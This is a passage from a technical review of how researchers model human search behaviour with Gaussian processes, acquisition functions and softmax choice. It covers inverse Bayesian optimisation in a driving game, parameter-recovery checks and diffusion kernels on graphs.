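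| 10 | 0.22 | Effectively 0 | No |

In the first three cases, the correct value usually had the lowest cost within one or two choices after the initial designs. This happened even for Λ = 0.1 and Λ = 1, where random designs are almost uncorrelated, because these searches kept returning to points near earlier designs. Correlations are higher there, and the choice of kernel matters.

With Λ = 10, even fairly close designs are nearly unrelated. EI is almost the same everywhere, so the search becomes random and its trajectory contains hardly any information about the kernel. Sexton and Ren note that a very low α would produce the same behaviour. The method therefore can't distinguish a person who hardly generalises from one who generalises well but chooses at random. They consider this unimportant in practice, because random searches are rarely worth imitating. The distinction matters more to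 a psychologist, who may want to know why somebody searched badly.

An algorithm could search better by learning from another searcher. Bayesian-optimisation software usually tunes its kernel by choosing the weights that best explain the scores so far, whereas the inverse method chooses the weights that best explain where a searcher went next. In a further simulation, Sexton and Ren started one algorithm with the poor setting Λ = 10 and let it learn from the trajectory of a searcher with Λ = 0.01. This algorithm did better than one that tuned itself in the usual way. The advantage disappeared on functions of two variables, perhaps because a few results are enough to tune a kernel with so few variables.

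These tests show that the calculation works when the model is correct and the choice is between four kernels that differ by factors of ten. Fitting a player is much harder, because there are 31 separate weights and the player may not follow the model at all.

### What happened with two players

Sexton and Ren applied the method to P2 and P3, the players with the second and third highest scores. P2 reached the second highest score within 31 plays and P3 reached the third highest within 73, while the top scorer needed 150.

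The exploration rule explained both players' runs less well than EI did, even at the start. Sexton and Ren concluded that the two players probably hadn't explored before trying to improve, and suggested that people understand a driving game quickly. The simulations give a reason to doubt this conclusion, because every simulated search began with ten exploratory designs, yet under the strict version of the exploration rule (a = 10) the method attributed the whole trajectory to Bayesian optimisation. A player could also explore without moving as far as possible from every earlier run, for example by trying out the brakes.

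To find each player's weights, Sexton and Ren set K₀ to 2 and searched from ten starting points, because the cost function has many local minima. They then ran a Bayesian-optimisation algorithm with those weights, starting from the player's first two runs and adding 180 more. For comparison, they also ran it with every weight set to 1, the default, and with weights tuned in the usual way to P2's scores. They report repeating each search 20 times in the text but 30 times in a figure caption.

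The versions tuned to the players' choices did better than the other two throughout and were the only ones to pass the players' best scores within 100 iterations, but they improved much more slowly than the players had. P2's weights worked slightly better than P3's. All versions ended with the best drive ratio, so the remaining differences came from how they drove.

People also make fast early progress in other design problems. Semiconductor Engineering's *Virtual Process Game To Benchmark Performance of Humans And Computers* describes a 2023 experiment by Kanarik and colleagues, in which engineers and algorithms competed to develop a chip-making process. The engineers were better at the start, but the algorithms were far cheaper near the target. When skilled engineers began the work and an algorithm finished it, the cost was half that of using engineers alone.

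That strategy suggests a comparison missing from the ecoRacer experiment, where the algorithm received only a player's first two runs. Sexton and Ren could also have given the default algorithm all 31 of P2's runs, to test whether the recovered weights add anything beyond the designs P2 had already found.

### Whether the weights describe the players

The comparison of scores is good evidence for Sexton and Ren's practical claim that a player's trajectory can improve an algorithm, but much weaker evidence about how the players chose. Unlike Wu and colleagues, who tested their model's predictions on clicks left out of the fitting, Sexton and Ren did not test whether their fitted model could predict left-out runs. The model could therefore improve the search without describing the player any better.

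The improvement may have other causes. In a space with 31 variables between −1 and 1, two random designs are on average a squared distance of about 21 apart. The default weight of 1 gives their results a correlation of about one in a billion, compared with 0.81 for a weight of 0.01. The default algorithm therefore learns almost nothing about distant designs, and smaller weights might help it regardless of whose search they came from. The problem is less severe for designs close to earlier ones, but a version with every weight set to 0.01 would have been a stronger baseline.

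The version tuned to P2's scores had a different weakness, because it had to estimate 31 weights from about 31 scores. The inverse method used the same number of runs, but each choice gave it a position on all 31 variables, so it may have produced better weights simply because it had more data. Weights from a player who searched badly would be a useful control. If they improved the algorithm as much as P2's did, the benefit would have little to do with P2's skill.

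Sexton and Ren also didn't compare their model with a simpler description of the players. A player who keeps their best run and changes one stretch of it at a time will produce a cluster of similar designs around a good score. Expected improvement (EI) is often high near such designs, so the inverse method could probably find weights that fit this player fairly well. Sexton and Ren discuss a finding by Egan and colleagues that people solving design problems with few variables searched more effectively when they changed one variable at a time. Sexton and Ren doubt that this applies to a familiar activity like driving, but they didn't test it on the recorded runs.

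Different solutions can also have similar scores. The best player's run, a high-scoring run by the algorithm and the theoretical optimum had similar scores, and all involved braking towards the end, but their control signals were otherwise quite different.

Sexton and Ren warn that a short session may not determine the weights well, and suggest paying players for more runs when their search is effective but the estimates are uncertain. They also suspect that players improved faster than the algorithm because they used intuitive knowledge of physics, which the kernel doesn't contain.

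### Learning a goal or learning how to search

The method closely resembles inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward someone is pursuing from their actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and finds a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that collects as much of it as possible. The inverse method is useful for activities like driving, where people have preferences but can't easily write them down as a formula.

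Sexton and Ren compare their method with the maximum entropy version that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. In that version, the probability of the observed actions is proportional to the exponential of their total reward. Sexton and Ren use the exponential of EI in the same way. Both methods choose the parameters that make the observed behaviour most likely, and both need a normalising total like Z, which changes with the parameters and takes a lot of computation.

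Ziebart and colleagues' way of calculating Z requires a manageable number of states and actions. In Bayesian optimisation the next choice depends on every result so far, so the state has to include the whole trajectory. With ten options and 20 tries, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of choices, even without counting the different results. Sexton and Ren's design space is continuous, so they estimate Z by sampling.

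Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrations are nearly optimal and aims to explain why they are good. Sexton and Ren's inverse Bayesian optimisation assumes only that the player searches effectively, so even poor runs are useful if they help to show how the player moved on to better ones. In ecoRacer, inverse reinforcement learning would aim to explain why a skilled player brakes at a certain point on the track, while inverse Bayesian optimisation would aim to explain why the player braked later on the next run.

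The methods also estimate different things. Inverse reinforcement learning usually estimates an unknown reward. Sexton and Ren assume that the player wants to improve on the best score and follows EI, and they estimate how the player generalises. Sandholtz and colleagues instead fix the surrogate and estimate the acquisition function.

Ren and colleagues had earlier used the players' runs in a third way. They trained a classifier on all the successful runs to predict which designs were likely to finish the track, and let the algorithm search only where the classifier predicted success, which was 0.02 per cent of the space. This gave the algorithm a clear early advantage on four new tracks, one of them five times as long as the original. Sexton and Ren have no comparable result for their weights. They list transfer to other problems as an open question, because a strategy that suits one problem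 may not suit the next.

### Imitating designers without a surrogate

Later researchers have often imitated designers without modelling what those designers believe about untried designs. Raina, McComb and Cagan (2019), in *Learning to design from humans*, used records of 48 engineering students who worked in teams of three to design trusses, the frameworks of bars that support roofs and bridges. Their neural network compressed a picture of each truss into 512 numbers and predicted the next picture from the previous five. It received no information about strength, weight or the purpose of the structure. A separate program turned each predicted picture into a change to the truss.

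Simulated teams using this network produced workable trusses with strength-to-weight ratios close to those of the students' designs. About every 48 moves, each team switched to its best current truss, the only time performance affected the search. As in ecoRacer, people were more efficient at the beginning.

The network explained 81 per cent of the variance in the next design on sequences it hadn't seen. This figure is hard to interpret because a single move changes only a small part of a truss, so predicting no change would probably score well too. The quality of the finished trusses is more informative. An imitator can reach good designs by copying typical moves, without a surrogate or an estimate of improvement, so good results alone can't show that a designer uses either.

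*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Predicting Human Design Actions* (2022) is a little closer to inverse reinforcement learning. Its simulated designer learns from a reward based on sequences of actions that were common among people designing a solar energy system. The simulated designer predicted people's actions more accurately than a Markov chain, which uses only the probabilities of moving from one kind of action to the next.

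### Fitting choices when the beliefs are on screen

Chaudhari, Bilionis and Panchal, in *Descriptive Models of Sequential Decisions in Engineering Design*, stayed with Bayesian optimisation but avoided inferring the kernel. They gave 63 students 18 design problems each, and every problem had a single variable and an unknown performance curve. After every test, the screen showed a GP's prediction with an uncertainty band. Because all the students saw their results summarised in the same way, the researchers could concentrate on how they used the summary.

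Students could pay 2 units for a noisy computer simulation or 8 for an exact test of a prototype, from a total budget of 20, 40 or 60. In half the problems they could keep unspent money. Chaudhari and colleagues used the same exponential choice rule as Sexton and Ren, but compared several acquisition functions. In one version of UCB, the exploration weight β shrank with every test. Another version used this rule only for simulations and assumed that students chose designs for exact tests by the predicted mean alone.

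These two models described the choice of the next design better than EI or PI, including on problems left out of the fitting, so their extra parameters don't explain the advantage. In the first model, β started between about 5 and 7 and fell by 10 to 16 per cent with each test. That is far above the roughly 0.5 found in the grid experiments, perhaps because the students could see the uncertainty on the screen and earned money only for their best exact result.

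Chaudhari and colleagues also let the models search on their own, adding rules for when to pay for an exact test and when to stop. The combination that best described the students found better designs than one based on expected improvement, but spent so much on tests that its net payoff was lower. This is a good reason not to judge how well a model describes people by how well it searches.

The experiment had only one variable, so its results may not carry over to ecoRacer. If they do, the kernel weights that Sexton and Ren estimated would reflect a player's taste for exploration as well as how the player generalises. A player who favours uncertain designs more than EI does will make choices that EI fits poorly, and the fitting procedure can compensate only by changing α and the kernel weights.

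## Separating what searchers believe from how much they explore

Chaudhari and colleagues showed students the predictions on screen, so they could study exploration without guessing what the students believed. In most studies, researchers see only the choices and have to infer both what people believe and how strongly they favour uncertain options. Different combinations of the two can lead to the same choice.

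### One choice, two explanations

Suppose again that a searcher on the four-position line has seen a result of 1 at position 0 and then tries position 2. An "explorer" with ℓ = 1 and β = 3 would choose position 2 because it is uncertain, whereas a "generaliser" with ℓ = 2 and β = 1 would choose it mainly because the good result at position 0 raises expectations further along the line. With τ = 0.1, the explorer chooses position 2 with probability 0.59 and the generaliser with probability 0.53, so the choice gives almost no evidence about which of them made it.

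The researcher could tell the explorer from the generaliser by asking each what result they expect at position 2. The explorer would answer 0.14 and the generaliser 0.61. The generaliser would also be more confident, with a standard deviation of 0.80 compared with the explorer's 0.99.

Further choices may also separate them, depending on what the searcher does. If position 2 yields 0.6, the next choice has the following probabilities.

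| Next choice | Explorer | Generaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Position 1 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Position 2 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Position 3 | 0.59 | 0.02 |

A move to position 3 would be strong evidence for the explorer, and a return to position 0 would be evidence for the generaliser. A move to position 1 would provide very little evidence either way.

The grid experiments show the same trade-off. In Experiment 1 of Wu and colleagues, the median ℓ was 0.50 for the GP with UCB and 1.94 without the uncertainty bonus. In Experiment 2, removing the bonus from the models that favour nearby tiles raised the median from 0.76 to 14.4, at which even two tiles ten steps apart in the same row have a correlation of 0.79. Without the bonus, a model can explain why people open unfamiliar tiles only by assuming that they expect high rewards there, and a large ℓ extends high expectations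 to distant tiles.

The true length-scales were 1 and 2. A researcher who fitted only the model without the bonus would therefore have concluded that people in Experiment 2 generalised far too widely, rather than too narrowly. The models with the bonus predicted choices much better, which is a good reason to prefer their shorter length-scale estimates.

### Asking people what they expect

In the last round of both the grid task and the striped-pattern task, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked participants to make 15 choices, then estimate the rewards of ten options they hadn't tried and rate their confidence. The parameters fitted to people's choices also predicted these judgments.

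The fitted ℓ was similar in the two tasks, but β was lower and τ higher for the striped patterns. The confidence ratings indicate that people were sensitive to their own uncertainty in both tasks. This is evidence against an explanation of the lower β that the choices alone might suggest, which is that people didn't realise which patterns they knew little about. With the patterns, they either couldn't use their uncertainty to guide their search or chose not to.

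### Can the fitting procedure identify the right model?

When researchers have only people's choices as data, they can at least check whether their procedure would recover the right model and parameter values if one of their models were true. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends doing this before interpreting any fitted parameter. Researchers simulate choices from a model with known parameter values, then analyse them as if they came from people. Model recovery succeeds if the model that generated the choices fits them best, and parameter recovery succeeds if the fitted values are close to the true ones.

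Wu and colleagues used each participant's fitted parameters to simulate two searchers, one who generalised with a GP and one who learned about each tile separately. Both used UCB, and in Experiments 2 and 3 both favoured nearby tiles. The table gives the number of simulated searchers for whom the correct model fitted best.

| Experiment | GP searchers | Separate learners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 of 81 | 71 of 81 |
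| 2 | 77 of 80 | 69 of 80 |
| 3 | 70 of 80 | 68 of 80 |

In Experiment 1, the procedure identified GP searchers no more reliably than chance. But it mistook only 10 of the 81 separate learners for GP searchers, so most of its errors counted against the GP model. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes the GP's success with real participants more convincing.

Their argument depends on Wilson and Collins's distinction between the chance that the correct model is selected and the chance that the selected model is correct. One of Wilson and Collins's examples compares five models of choices between two slot machines. Random responding is always selected when it is the true model, but it is the true model only 54 per cent of the time when it is selected. The most complex model is selected only 30 per cent of the time when it is true, but it is the true model 97 per cent of the time when it is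 selected.

The same calculation works for the grid experiments. If GP searchers and separate learners are equally common, the winning model in Experiment 1 is the right one 80 per cent of the time when it is the GP (41 of 51 wins) and 64 per cent of the time when it is separate learning (71 of 111). In Experiment 2 the figures are 88 and 96 per cent. Experiment 1 therefore supports the claim that many people generalise, but it is poor evidence that any particular person does not generalise. Experiment 2 allows fairly safe conclusions about individuals, provided that one of the two models is right.

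In Experiment 2, the average pseudo-R² for real participants was 0.38 for the GP and 0.36 for separate learning. For simulated GP searchers, the averages were just as close, 0.34 and 0.32, yet the GP was still the better model for 77 of the 80. We should therefore expect a small difference in average scores even if everyone generalises.

Experiment 1 is more puzzling. The two models scored 0.40 and 0.39 on simulated GP searchers, but 0.29 and 0.09 on people. Real participants were much easier than simulated searchers to tell apart from separate learners, so the simulations must have differed from people in some relevant way. Perhaps the simulated searchers settled on a good tile and kept repeating it, which both models predict well. If so, 41 out of 81 understates how well the models can be told apart on the real data, but it also suggests that the GP model misses something about how people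 search a row of tiles.

Wu and colleagues' test covers only these two ways of learning, so it doesn't show whether the procedure could distinguish UCB from EI, or a GP searcher from someone who follows a simple habit.

### Can it recover ℓ, β and τ?

Wu and colleagues also compared the parameters they had used to simulate GP searchers with the values they recovered. They report Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

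| Experiment | ℓ | β | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

If there are no ties, a value of 0.30 for this correlation means that the procedure puts two randomly chosen searchers in the right order 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At 0.77, it does so about 89 per cent of the time.

Wu and colleagues describe all the correlations as very high, but this overstates the one for β in Experiment 1, where the estimates are too noisy to show which of two people explores more. They can still support comparisons of group averages, such as the lower average β among people who had to accumulate points, because much of the noise cancels out across dozens of participants. Comparisons between individuals are more reasonable in Experiments 2 and 3, especially for ℓ.

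A rank correlation can't reveal a bias that affects every searcher in the same way. If the procedure halved every β, the correlation would still be 1. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend plotting recovered values against true ones. They also recommend simulating searchers with unrelated parameters and checking whether the recovered values of different parameters correlate, which would suggest a trade-off like the one between the explorer and the generaliser. The correlations in the table compare each parameter's true values only with its own recovered values.

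These checks matter most when researchers use the parameters to explain a difference between groups. In the Parkinson's study by Meder and colleagues, 34 patients off medication had a smaller ℓ and a larger β than 35 controls. The explorer differs from the generaliser in the same way, so one of these differences could partly be a by-product of the other. The comparison between patients off medication and 34 patients on medication has the same problem to a lesser degree. Those on medication had a clearly lower β, but the evidence about ℓ was inconclusive.

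There is also a possible trade-off between β and τ. Softmax divides the UCB score by τ, so the choice probabilities depend on

m(x)/τ + (β/τ) s(x)

When β is very large, the predicted reward m(x) hardly matters and choices depend almost entirely on the ratio β/τ, so doubling both parameters makes little difference. Meder and colleagues found no average difference in τ and concluded that Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration. But both β and τ varied much more among patients off medication than in the other groups, as we would expect if some of these patients' data determined little more than the ratio.

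Patients off medication explored more, in that only 3 per cent of their choices returned to a tile they had already opened, compared with 26 per cent for controls. It is unclear which parameter explains this. *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* reports robust parameter recovery for a very similar task with 281 people aged 5 to 55. But recovery can succeed in one range of parameters and fail in another, so the most useful test would simulate searchers with the patients' parameter values. Meder and colleagues also asked participants to predict the rewards of five unopened tiles, and those answers could help to separate ℓ from β.

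### A task in which beliefs are nearly known

Sandholtz and colleagues tried to avoid the ambiguity by designing a task in which they already knew roughly what people believed. Their 28 participants each played 228 to 716 rounds of the hotspot game. Every round began at the centre of a disc nine inches across and lasted 3 to 10 moves, but participants didn't know how many.

The main reason for rejecting a GP is that participants knew the score fell steadily with distance from the hotspot. If a first move raises the score by 5 points, a participant expects another move in the same direction to add about 5 more, for a total gain of about 10, because the hotspot is usually far away. A GP with the smooth kernel, a prior mean equal to the starting score and an ℓ equal to the length of one move would instead predict a total gain of 4.1, less than the 5 already gained. Under this GP, continuing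 straight ahead would count as risky exploration, although for the participant it is the safest way to gain points. With a larger ℓ, the GP's prediction would be closer to the participant's, but the researcher would then have to estimate ℓ along with the exploration weight.

The researchers instead used a tilted plane as the surrogate. Before the first move, the participant does not know which way the plane slopes. The first move reveals the slope along one line but not across it. On the second move, the participant must choose between continuing along that line, which exploits what they have learned, and turning to learn the slope across it.

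The researchers also varied the steepness of the slope at random between rounds. If the steepness had been constant, participants could have combined it with the result of the first move to work out how steep the sideways slope was. They would then have learned much less from the second move.

The algebra is short if both moves have the maximum length. Let r₀ be the starting score, Δ the change in score after the first move and θ the angle between the second move and the first. Let u be the standard deviation of the change that the participant expects from a full sideways move. Leaving out a tiny error term and the slight effect of the prior on the known slope, the prediction for the second move has this mean and standard deviation:

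m(θ) = r₀ + Δ(1 + cos θ)

s(θ) = u |sin θ|

The mean is highest straight ahead after a gain and straight back after a loss. The uncertainty is highest at a right angle. After a gain, UCB is highest at the angle where

tan θ = βu/Δ

The searcher turns by 63 degrees when Δ = 5, u = 10 and β = 1, and goes straight ahead when β = 0.

Some ambiguity remains, because u = 20 and β = 0.5 also give 63 degrees. Sandholtz and colleagues themselves chose the prior spread of the slopes, so any positive estimate of β depends on that choice. But they had to assume much less about people's beliefs than researchers who fit a GP do.

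Only the second move reveals much about exploration. The first is a guess, because the participant has no information about direction. After a second move with any sideways component, three scores determine the whole plane, so in theory the participant knows which way the hotspot lies. All the acquisition functions then favour almost the same direction, so differences between people's later moves are weak evidence of how they value uncertainty.

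### From angles to a likelihood

Participants moved the maximum distance on 95 per cent of second moves, so the researchers modelled only the angle. For each acquisition function, they calculated the best angle for every possible change in score. They assumed that participants' actual angles follow a wrapped Cauchy distribution centred on the best angle. This distribution is a bell-like curve on a circle that allows for occasional large errors.

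Turning left and turning right are equally informative, so the distribution often has two peaks, one on each side of the first move. One parameter sets how widely the angles scatter, and another sets how often the participant favours one side. Multiplying the probabilities of all the second moves gives the likelihood, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior over PI, EI and UCB with different exploration settings.

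Under softmax, people make larger errors when the options' scores are close together, but in the hotspot model a participant's errors have the same spread however much a wrong turn would matter.

Sandholtz and colleagues tested the method by simulating 10, 100 or 1,000 rounds from known acquisition functions. The 95 per cent credible regions contained the true function in 83 to 99 per cent of simulations, depending on the function and the number of rounds.

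They also left the true family out of the comparison. With ten rounds, the credible regions usually included functions from both remaining families. With 1,000 rounds, the regions usually included functions from only one of these wrong families. For example, when the data came from PI with a margin of 15 points, the regions always included an EI function and never a UCB one. A narrow credible region is therefore not evidence that the true strategy is among the candidates.

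### Adding a minimum turn

The standard acquisition functions fitted some participants badly, partly because some people kept turning by a substantial angle even after a large gain from the first move. Under UCB, the best angle shrinks towards zero as that gain grows.

Sandholtz and colleagues therefore added a minimum turn, which rules out any second move too close to straight ahead after a gain or straight back after a loss. They fitted each version to 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. The summed log-likelihood rose from −2036 for the standard functions to −1844 with one minimum turn per person, and to −1709 with separate minimums for gains and losses.

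They conclude that nearly all participants explored more than standard acquisition functions can capture, but their results for individuals don't support "nearly all". They list nine of the 28 participants as always exploitative, and a tenth, whom they don't list, also has a minimum turn of zero after both gains and losses. For eight people, the extra parameters left the predictions practically unchanged or made them worse. Three people account for 43 per cent of the total improvement. A fairer conclusion is that the minimum turn improved predictions for about 20 people, and for some of them only slightly.

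They also conclude that UCB describes most people best, but 25 of the 28 have an estimated exploration weight (β) of zero. With that setting, UCB gives the same recommendations as PI with no margin. The researchers chose to report the result as UCB because UCB had fitted these people best before they added the minimum turn. In the final model, nearly all of the exploration comes from the minimum turn rather than the uncertainty bonus. This makes the arbitrary choice of u less important, because when β is zero, UCB recommends the same angle whatever u is.

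For someone with a β of zero, the final model predicts the same turn after a gain of any size. One participant, for example, turned about 28 degrees after gains and headed about 37 degrees away from straight back after losses. This could be deliberate exploration or a habit of moving the hand in a certain way. Four participants strongly preferred turning right and one preferred turning left. The recovery simulations don't show which explanation is right, because they covered only the standard functions.

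### Why studies disagree about exploration

Candelieri and colleagues summed up their players' behaviour as "greed is good". Wu and colleagues found a moderate exploration weight of about 0.5, while Chaudhari and colleagues found values of 5 or more. These results are easier to reconcile if we consider what each task rewarded and what each group counted as exploration.

Information is useful only if the searcher has moves left in which to use it. In Borji and Itti's experiments, students with two clicks chose places where the model predicted high results, while those who could continue as long as they liked began with uncertain places. In the hotspot game, the second move is never the last. One participant turned at almost exactly a right angle every time, gaining an average of only 0.12 points from the second move but 13.8 from the third. Participants with larger minimum turns gained less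 on the second move and more on the third, and their total gains were not significantly different.

PI, EI and UCB don't account for the number of remaining moves. A participant who plans ahead has a good reason to turn slightly even after a large gain, because knowing the sideways slope will help on every later move. A turn of 28 degrees reduces the expected gain from that move by only about 12 per cent. Some of the exploration "beyond" the standard functions may therefore be ordinary planning.

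The reward rule matters too, because every poor result lowers the total of people who have to accumulate points. In Wu and colleagues' Experiments 1 and 3, β was 0.10 and 0.15 lower for these participants than for those looking for the maximum. But the reward rule can't explain why players in Candelieri and colleagues' study were greedy, because they were looking for the highest score and lost little by exploring.

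Whether a choice counts as greedy depends on the surrogate. Someone who expects a rising trend to continue is being greedy when they try a point beyond the best one so far. A GP with a short ℓ predicts a lower result there, so under that surrogate the choice can only be exploration. People in function-learning experiments tend to expect straight lines, so some of the positive β found with the smooth kernel may reflect confidence in a trend rather than exploration.

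Limits on movement also change what exploitation means. On Wu and colleagues' grids, people can exploit a good tile by clicking it again. In the hotspot game, repeating a position gains nothing and participants can't jump to a distant one, so exploitation means keeping to a promising direction. A β from one of these tasks is therefore not a general measure of how exploratory a person is.

### Recovery tests to run before interpreting a parameter

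Even perfect recovery is a best case, as Wilson and Collins point out, because the process behind real choices is probably more complicated than any of the models. Failed recovery, however, is a good reason not to interpret a parameter. The most useful tests for a search model are these:

1. Simulate searchers with parameters in the range fitted to real people and with the same number of rounds and choices. Plot the recovered values against the true ones to look for bias as well as noise.
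2. Draw ℓ, β and τ independently, then check whether the recovered values are correlated with one another.
3. Simulate data from every model in the comparison, including simple habits. Count how often each model wins, and calculate how often a win is correct.
4. Compare the simulated searches with the real ones, including how often searchers repeat a choice and how far they move. If they differ, the recovery results may not apply to people.
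5. Simulate searchers with a habit that the fitted model lacks, and see which parameters change. When Wilson and Collins left a preference for one side out of a learning model, its estimates of learning rate and randomness became much less accurate.
6. Before attributing a group difference to one parameter, simulate groups that differ only in that parameter and check that the fitted values of the others stay the same.

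## Extending the model to discrete and many-variable spaces

In almost every task so far, the options had positions, such as a place on a line or a tile on a grid, and the kernel used the distance between them directly. When the options are catalysts or combinations of product features, a researcher needs a kernel that specifies which options are alike. The formulas for the GP's mean and variance, the acquisition functions and the softmax rule stay the same.

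The researcher can't fill in a table of similarities by intuition, because the entries can be inconsistent. Suppose f(A), f(B) and f(C) each have a variance of 1, and the correlation is 0.9 between f(A) and f(B), 0.9 between f(B) and f(C), and 0 between f(A) and f(C). The variance of f(A) − f(B) + f(C) would then be 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6, but a variance can't be negative. A construction that always produces a valid kernel is safer.

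### A kernel for networks

Kondor and Lafferty (2002), in *Diffusion Kernels on Graphs and Other Discrete Input Spaces*, based a kernel for discrete spaces on the equation for the spread of heat. The options are the nodes of a graph, and edges join the ones that are directly related, like neighbouring stations on a metro map.

Imagine putting one unit of heat on a node. In each short time step of length δ, every node passes a fraction δ of its heat along each of its edges. If h is the column of heat values, one step changes it to (I − δL)h, where

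L = D − A

The matrix A has a 1 for every pair of joined nodes and a 0 elsewhere. D has the number of edges at each node on its diagonal. Dividing a total time γ into more and more steps leads to the diffusion kernel:

K = lim (I − γL/n)ⁿ = exp(−γL)

Each entry of K is the heat that reaches one node from another by time γ, and the model uses it as the covariance between their values. When γ is close to zero, the searcher learns about each option separately, and when it is very large, the searcher expects all connected options to have the same value. On a very fine grid, the diffusion kernel becomes the smooth kernel with ℓ = √(2γ), so γ = 2 corresponds roughly to ℓ = 2.

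We can see what the edges contribute by setting γ = 0.5 and comparing the four-position line with a ring, which has an extra edge between positions 0 and 3.

| Positions | Correlation on the line | Correlation on the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

On the ring, a good result at position 0 raises expectations at position 3 as much as at position 1. The correlation between positions 0 and 2 also doubles, because heat can now reach position 2 from both sides.

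As a side effect, the diffusion kernel gives the two ends of the line a higher prior variance (0.67) than the middle (0.47), because heat leaves a node with one edge more slowly. A UCB searcher with no results yet would therefore prefer dead ends. A researcher who doesn't want this difference in variance can divide each covariance by the standard deviations of its two nodes, which leaves only the correlations.

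### Yes/no designs

Designs made of yes/no choices also form a graph. As GeometricKernels' *Kernels on the Hypercube Graph* explains, an edge joins two designs if they differ in exactly one feature. With N features the graph has 2ᴺ nodes, so 30 features give more than a billion, far too many for the matrix calculation.

Fortunately, the kernel has a simple form. A single feature is a graph with two nodes and one edge. After time γ, the starting node holds (1 + e^(−2γ))/2 of the heat and the other node holds (1 − e^(−2γ))/2. The correlation between the two is the ratio of these amounts:

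ρ = (1 − e^(−2γ)) / (1 + e^(−2γ))

Heat spreads along each feature independently of the others, so the amounts for different features multiply. Two designs that differ in d features therefore have a correlation of

ρᵈ

With ρ = 0.5 (γ = 0.55), designs that differ in one, two and three features have correlations of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The smooth kernel gives the same correlations if the researcher codes each feature as 0 or 1 and sets ℓ to 0.85.

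The factor ρ also sets how much the searcher expects features to interact. Under this kernel, effects that depend on a combination of exactly m features account for a share of the prior variance equal to

C(N, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵐ, with p = (1 − ρ)/2

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to pick m features from N. When ρ = 0.5 and there are three features, separate effects of single features account for 42 per cent of the variance and combinations for 16 per cent. The rest is a level shared by all designs. With ten features, separate effects account for only 19 per cent and combinations for about three quarters. The same ρ thus represents a fairly simple view of a small problem and a very complicated view of a large one.

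Adding features also changes the predicted choices. Suppose a searcher with β = 1, τ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and a prior mean of 0 has tried one design and seen a result of 1. The designs that differ from it by one feature have the highest UCB score. With three features, the searcher chooses one of these designs with probability 0.79. With ten features, the probability is 0.17, because ten designs are one change away but 252 are five changes away, and softmax gives each of them some probability. Someone who changes one feature in most tries will therefore appear to have a much lower τ in the larger task.

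Large spaces also make the model harder to compute. *Acquisition Function-Guided Generation for Bayesian Optimization over Discrete Spaces* (2026) points out that finding the highest-scoring design is generally hard, because the gradient methods that work on continuous spaces don't apply directly. People can't score a billion designs either. In *Cognitive microfoundations of search*, Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and Amidi cite an argument by Smaldino and Richerson that most real situations require people to come up with options, not just select from a list. A softmax over every possible design doesn't model how people come up with those options.

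### Human tests on graphs and feature combinations

Wu, Schulz and Gershman (2020), in *Inference and Search on Graph-Structured Spaces*, tested the diffusion kernel first on predictions and then on search. In the prediction experiment, 100 people saw 30 small metro maps with the number of passengers at three, five or seven stations. They estimated the number at another station and rated their confidence. The researchers compared the GP with two simple rules, averaging either the nearest known stations or all known stations within a certain number of stops. The GP best predicted the estimates of 68 people. Its uncertainty also tracked their confidence, while the averaging rules make no predictions about confidence.

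In the search experiment, 98 people played ten rounds on graphs with 64 nodes. Each round began with one node open, and participants had 25 clicks to collect as many points as possible. The rewards came from a GP with γ = 2. The researchers fitted four models, each with a bonus for repeating the last choice: the diffusion kernel with UCB, separate learning with UCB, and the two averaging rules.

The table shows how many people each type of model predicted best. It also includes the results of the 2020 comparison between a grid and striped patterns, in which Wu and colleagues used the smooth kernel.

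| Task | GP | Separate learning | Averaging rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting on metro maps | 68 | – | 32 |
| Searching a graph | 34 | 27 | 37 |
| Searching a grid | 93 | 36 | – |
| Searching striped patterns | 85 | 44 | – |

On the search graphs, the two averaging rules together best described more people than the GP did. Wu and colleagues estimate a 0.86 probability that the GP is the most common of the four models in the population, but this doesn't mean that 86 per cent of people search like a GP. The two averaging rules also express very similar ideas, so they split support between them.

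Near the end of the task, the averaging rules predicted what people expected from unopened nodes just as well as the GP did. The main evidence for the GP is again that its uncertainty matched people's confidence ratings. In simulated searches, all the models earned less than people did, though the GP came closest. The GP was also much better at describing people who earned more (the correlation between performance and its prediction error was −0.83), so it may be a better model of good searchers than of typical ones.

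Two features of the design make this a weaker test of the diffusion kernel than it seems. The researchers built each graph by removing 40 per cent of the edges of an 8 × 8 grid, which leaves about 67. Connecting 64 nodes takes at least 63 edges, so the graphs had hardly any loops. The kernel's ability to combine several routes between two nodes therefore made little difference. The software that drew the graphs also tends to place connected nodes close together, so people might simply have expected nodes that were close on the screen to have similar rewards. A smooth kernel based on screen positions would have been a useful comparison.

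The striped patterns are a step towards feature combinations. The 64 patterns combined eight tilts with eight numbers of stripes, and participants first had to match target patterns until they got nine out of ten right. The GP's simulated learning curves were close to people's in both tasks, while the separate learner's were much too low. Practice on the grid improved later performance with the patterns, but not the other way round.

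The average ℓ was similar in the two tasks, but individuals didn't necessarily generalise to the same extent in both. The rank correlation between a person's two values of ℓ was only 0.13, so knowing which of two people generalised more widely on the grid would let you guess correctly who did so with the patterns about 57 per cent of the time. Random exploration was more consistent, with a correlation of 0.43 for τ. The experiment supports using the smooth kernel for non-spatial features, but because tilt and number of stripes are ordered, like positions on the grid, it doesn't show how people generalise between unordered categories such as materials or catalysts.

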